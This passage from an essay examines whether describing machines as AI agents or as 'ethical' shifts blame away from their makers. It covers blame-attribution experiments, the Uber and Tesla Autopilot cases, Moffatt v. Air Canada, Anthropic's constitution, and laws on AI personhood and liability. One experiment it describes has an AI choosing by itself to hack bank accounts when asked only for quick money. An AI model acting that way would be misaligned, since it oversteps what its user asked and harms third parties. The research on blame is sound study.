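| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| P167's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| P099's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| P033's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

P167 moved all 15 points to the deployer. P099 wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and kept the three remaining parties in almost the same proportions as before. P033 gave the victim 15 more points and the user ten more, but took ten from the deployer even though there was now more blame to divide.

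Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for the movement of the AI's fault to anyone but the deployer. Absolute leakage is the rise in the victim's share plus the rise in the user's. It is zero for P167, 8 points for P099 and 25 for P033. Proportional leakage counts only the increase beyond what simple rescaling would give when the AI drops out. If the AI first had *a* points and another party had *s*, rescaling would give that party 100*s*/(100 − *a*). In the example, that is about 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the user. P099's answer matches these figures after rounding, so it has no proportional leakage, while P033 gives the victim and user together about 17 points more than rescaling would.

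Allowing for small deviations, the researchers found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had received fault, or 73%. The fault went to the user alone in 31 of these records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. After excluding two records in which the AI had originally received all the fault, the researchers found proportional leakage in 26 of the remaining 95, or 27%. The shift favoured the deployer over the user in 13 of these records, over the victim in ten and over both in three.

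The higher figure depends on the view that the deployer ought to absorb everything the AI did wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give legal arguments for that view without committing themselves to it, and anyone who rejects it will not think that P099 let the company off. The 27% is better evidence of deflection, though some of it may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers to much the same question. All the records that blamed the AI also came from only 74 people. Because the experiment took the AI away instead of introducing it, it cannot show how much fault jurors would have assigned to the deployer if they had never thought of blaming the AI. It does add a different victim of deflection to the critics' case: the injured person, whose compensation may shrink as their share of the fault grows.

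In the last phase, the jurors saw what their percentages meant in money. Some learned of rules with a threshold, where one more percentage point of fault could cost the victim all compensation or make the deployer also pay the user's share. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 records crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group not told of such a rule. One juror, whose opinion of the company changed more than most, raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold. This juror assumed that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say.

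Jurors who saw AI as more human-like did not clearly assign more fault to the AI in the story. The correlation with fault was 0.12 for the belief that AI can plan and control itself and 0.11 for the belief that it can feel pain and pleasure, and both confidence intervals included zero. This seems to contradict Joo, but the test was weak. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that jurors used in daily life, not the one in the story, and 66% of jurors gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings.

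### Studies in which people still blame the makers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for quick money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. A machine that makes its own choices can thus reduce the blame on a person, but the reduction seems fair here because the user had not asked for anything wrong.

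A further experiment, with 159 participants, examined blame for the developer. In one version of the story, the developer discovered in testing that the AI could help attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer skipped adequate security tests and the AI chose the hacking itself. Participants blamed the AI much more in the second version (68 against 49), but they blamed the developer no less (82 against 78). Mentioning the developer lowered blame for the user who had asked for quick money, from 50 to 36, and barely changed blame for the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. They also take their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, although that idea concerns who deserves blame rather than whom people blame.

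Their developer was plainly negligent in both versions, and participants knew it. A company engaged in agency laundering would try to hide those facts. The experiment shows that people blame a developer whose faults they can see, but it provides little evidence about how they judge one that has drawn attention to its algorithm instead.

Blame can also shift when people rate each party on a separate scale. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked for quick money received a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment with a single AI. The two stories differed in other details, such as the user's political ambitions, so the description of the AI may not explain the drop. But the result suggests that people may blame a person less simply because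 the machinery sounds more complicated.

In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025), 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to either an AI therapist or a human therapist at a helpline. The therapist was caring, followed a script or was uncaring. When the human therapist was uncaring, participants blamed him far more than the founder who trained the helpline's staff. They did not blame the AI therapist significantly more than the founder of the company that developed it in any of the three versions. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better before "playing with people's lives". The human employee apparently deflected more blame from the founder than the AI did.

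Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, ran three studies with 628 people on automated driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, and did so about equally for humans and machines. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether the other was a human or a machine. If people treated makers the same way, blaming a machine would reduce the blame on its maker, as critics claim. But the humans in these scenarios had not built the machine. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, the human party had built it, and more blame for the AI did not mean less for the developer.

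When people work with an AI, they may even take on extra blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four studies (with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants) about two-member teams that process bank loans. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and nobody can tell which member caused it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between a human employee, who in some studies was the participant, and a teammate. The employee's share was between 7 and 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person. In the second study, part of the difference came from participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy.

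A machine is therefore a worse scapegoat than a colleague, at least in such teams, although participants in the first study still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility. The slider only let them divide responsibility between the AI and a junior employee, so they could not blame the bank that had put an AI on its lending team or the company that had sold it. The employee got more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a person, and may have been the wrong human to blame. Writers on moral crumple zones complain of this pattern. Similarly, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents where a human driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes, and blamed the human more.

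### Punishment with real money

These participants read invented cases and could blame anyone without consequences for themselves. The cases presented each party's actions as fact, whereas the public usually hears about an accident from reporters, lawyers and the company itself. Mock jurors answered alone on a website instead of deliberating with eleven other people. Most participants also came from a few English-speaking countries, and Joo points out that people who take online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology.

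In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) avoided some of these problems by bringing people into a laboratory and letting them punish one another. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to submit their own answers or rely on a substitute's. For some participants the substitute was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm. The result determined a third person's pay, and that person could then raise or lower the pay of the participant who had made the choice. The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform exactly as well as the human participants, so choosing it was no more reckless than choosing a human.

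When the substitute did well, it made no difference whether it was an algorithm or a human. When it did badly, people who had relied on the algorithm were treated significantly more leniently than those who had relied on a human. This is the strongest experimental support for the critics, because the harm and the punishment were both real, though small. However, it concerns people who hand a task to a machine, not those who build one. The participants did not seem to expect the leniency and were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person, but a company with lawyers and a public relations department might learn to expect it sooner.

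The leniency may depend on handing over the whole decision. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, studied people who acted selfishly after receiving advice. Others punished them equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but considered them more responsible if they had followed the AI. If this difference between advice and delegation is real, a nurse who consulted EthEl could expect no leniency, while a care home that let EthEl decide when to call the nurse might get some. But no single experiment has compared advice with delegation.

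*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, offers some evidence, again with money at stake, on how people see their own responsibility. Participants were given $10 to split with a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision and have it carry out the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. More generous people were also more likely to use the AI, so selfish people choosing it doesn't seem to explain the lower giving. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that the AI made selfishness easier on the conscience.

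### The label nobody has tested

None of these experiments varied whether a machine was described as ethical, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by telling all participants the same story about EthEl and a patient who fell ill after refusing her medicine. Some participants would read that the robot "weighs each refusal ethically", some that it "issues patient reminders", as Sharkey would prefer, and some that it is "accurate". They would all then rate how much blame the robot, its makers and the care home deserve, both separately and by dividing 100% among them. Another group could read a statement in which the care home explained the robot's principles but did not mention its cut in night staff.

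In the existing studies, giving a machine a name or a hobby, or calling it a "robot", led people to credit it with more of a mind and to blame it more, so calling it "ethical" probably would too. The studies offer little support for the prediction that people would then blame its makers less, since blame for the people in charge hardly changed when participants could rate it separately. The label could even increase blame for the company. Qiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed an agent more for a bad outcome when they had expected it to be more capable, and a company that advertises an ethical robot raises expectations of itself as well as of the robot.

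## What accidents, companies, courts and lawmakers show

A maker loses nothing when people in an experiment blame its robot. Real accidents, lawsuits and laws can show whether companies pay less, or face weaker rules, because they can blame a machine. But most of these involve ordinary automation that nobody presented as ethical, so they can't show whether calling a machine ethical makes that excuse work better.

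### Blame on the nearest human

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact, and the press soon focused on her. Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but he might still seek charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the car's factory-fitted safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

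In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses this case to explain the term. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is the person nearest an automated system, who absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, so the technology still looks faultless. The Uber driver may have been streaming a television programme, so she was hardly blameless. But Elish questions whether anyone could have done her job well, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to lose concentration and take over badly.

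Rules can produce the same result. Under American certification standards, Elish explains, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad handover causes a crash, the pilot is then the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

In 2019 Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, though the company settled with members of the victim's family. The driver, who was paid to watch the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Critics of ethical machines might have predicted that Uber would escape prosecution, but the blame fell on the driver, and nobody considered the car responsible.

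Elish writes about how the public sees blame, not legal liability, and she chose famous accidents to illustrate an idea rather than to measure how often it applies. Her counter-example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public heard about them almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, when the company knows far more than the press does.

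### The Autopilot verdict

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla had sold Autopilot as capable rather than moral, so this case too was about automation and not specifically about ethical machines.

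Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for, and should have checked more effectively that drivers were paying attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the victims.

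The damages a company owes can be out of proportion to its share of the blame. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's third came to $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed almost twice what it would have owed if the jury had found it wholly responsible but awarded no punitive damages.

The result depended on who sued. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that under most states' rules a driver who bore 67% of the fault would collect nothing. These rules give the moral crumple zone legal force, much as the threshold rules did in the mock-juror study.

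Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The states argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation objected to punishing Tesla when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

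A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, expects the bill's supporters to try again if the punitive award survives. There is therefore real pressure for weaker rules, but the people who want them appeal to innovation and the driver's fault, and neither argument depends on anyone regarding the machine as moral.

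Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his car hit a fire engine in California while on Autopilot. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) reported that Tesla reached a confidential settlement before a jury could hear the case. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. A company that advertised a robot as ethical might face a similar claim, especially if the advertising persuaded customers to supervise the robot less.

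Confidential settlements make it hard to know what companies pay. Companies can also withhold facts that victims need. Electrek reports that the judge in the Florida case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### Air Canada's chatbot

One company, Air Canada, came close to arguing that its software was responsible. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

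In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

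The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. But this was a small claim, an Air Canada employee defended it, and the decision does not bind other courts. The case is also not evidence about moral labels, because the chatbot was an ordinary support chatbot and Air Canada gave no information about how it worked.

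### A company that trains for good character

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is much closer to what the critics have in mind. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. In it, the company says it hopes Claude will be a good and wise agent and will use judgement as well as follow rules. Unlike the laboratory prototypes Alan Winfield was thinking of in 2019, Claude is on sale to the public.

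In the constitution, Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude" and gives this as a reason for Claude to place more trust in the company than in its customers. It also accepts full responsibility for its own actions, while admitting that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. Businesses that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use when they accept Anthropic's policies. If a user lies to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to the user. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions and own its mistakes.

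None of this transfers Anthropic's responsibility to Claude, just as hiring a killer doesn't absolve the client in Wallach and Allen's comparison. The constitution places some responsibility on customers and users. That is fair when a user has lied, but harder to justify when a business has used the model carefully and it fails anyway.

Joanna Bryson's general argument still supports two objections. First, the constitution is a training document, so a statement in it about responsibility does not by itself give an injured person anything to enforce. Anthropic's consumer terms, like those of many software companies, disclaim warranties and limit its liability. Second, the talk of ownership could encourage people to blame Claude for a harmful answer that may have resulted from Anthropic's decisions about training, testing and release. Crediting a machine with good character meets one condition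 for agency laundering. Whether Anthropic met the others would depend partly on whether, in explaining a particular harm, it discussed those decisions or only the model's character.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It asked the European Commission to consider several options for liability, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long term, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal concerned who would pay for damage and did not require a robot to have any moral ability. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

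Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued against the idea later that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, able to hold legal rights and duties as companies do. But a robot has only the money that somebody gives it, and a court cannot punish it in any way that matters to it. A manufacturer could therefore shift legal risk to an underfunded robot, and victims would win judgments that nobody had to pay. As a warning, they cited the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that was itself a legal person. It ran out of money in 1985, and the English courts refused to make its member states pay its debts.

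Defenders of limited personhood can reply that companies also shield their owners, and that the law manages this by requiring insurance and sometimes holding owners liable when they abuse that protection. A robot with a compulsory fund would give victims one obvious defendant, so they would not have to find out which of many programmers, suppliers and operators had made the mistake. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo compared such a fund to the *peculium*, the property that a Roman master allowed a slave to manage. But the *peculium* could also limit how much the master owed.

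The effect of personhood depends on who pays when the fund runs out. If the makers do, personhood adds little that compulsory insurance would not provide. Otherwise, it shields them from liability, as Bryson and her co-authors feared. Personhood would be more useful for an ownerless system that keeps running after its maker has gone out of business, but commercial products normally have an owner.

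More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and the Commission never turned it into legislation. In October 2020, Parliament itself adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the companies and public bodies that provide or deploy AI.

Three international documents, none legally binding, also place responsibility on people and organisations. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is the most explicit. Under it, ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and governments should not give AI systems legal personality. The OECD's principles, updated in 2024, make "AI actors", including developers and deployers, accountable according to their roles and the context, without setting out how responsibility is divided between them. The EU's 2019 expert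 guidelines call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility, such as audits and ways for victims to obtain redress, but do not specify who is ultimately responsible.

### Laws against blaming the machine

Some American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, as well as to such things as animals or natural features. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent companies from shifting liability to an AI as a legal person, but they do not decide which human or company should pay. At least one lawmaker thought companies might also use moral labels as an excuse, as critics fear. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, provides that calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce its owner's or developer's liability.

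California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was also at fault. A developer could therefore still use much of Matthias's argument about learning machines by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable, or could blame the user, as Tesla blamed McGee.

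The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter on manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive does not refute Matthias's argument about blame, because it only determines who must pay compensation.

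The directive also helps victims who cannot find out how a machine works. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

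A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue those whose carelessness with AI caused harm, including organisations that used it. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. As a result, the makers and deployers of a robot like EthEl would face different rules. If a defect in the robot's software kept it silent while a patient fell ill, the patient could sue the manufacturer under the new rules. If the harm came from the care home's staff cuts, the patient would have to prove the home's fault under national law.
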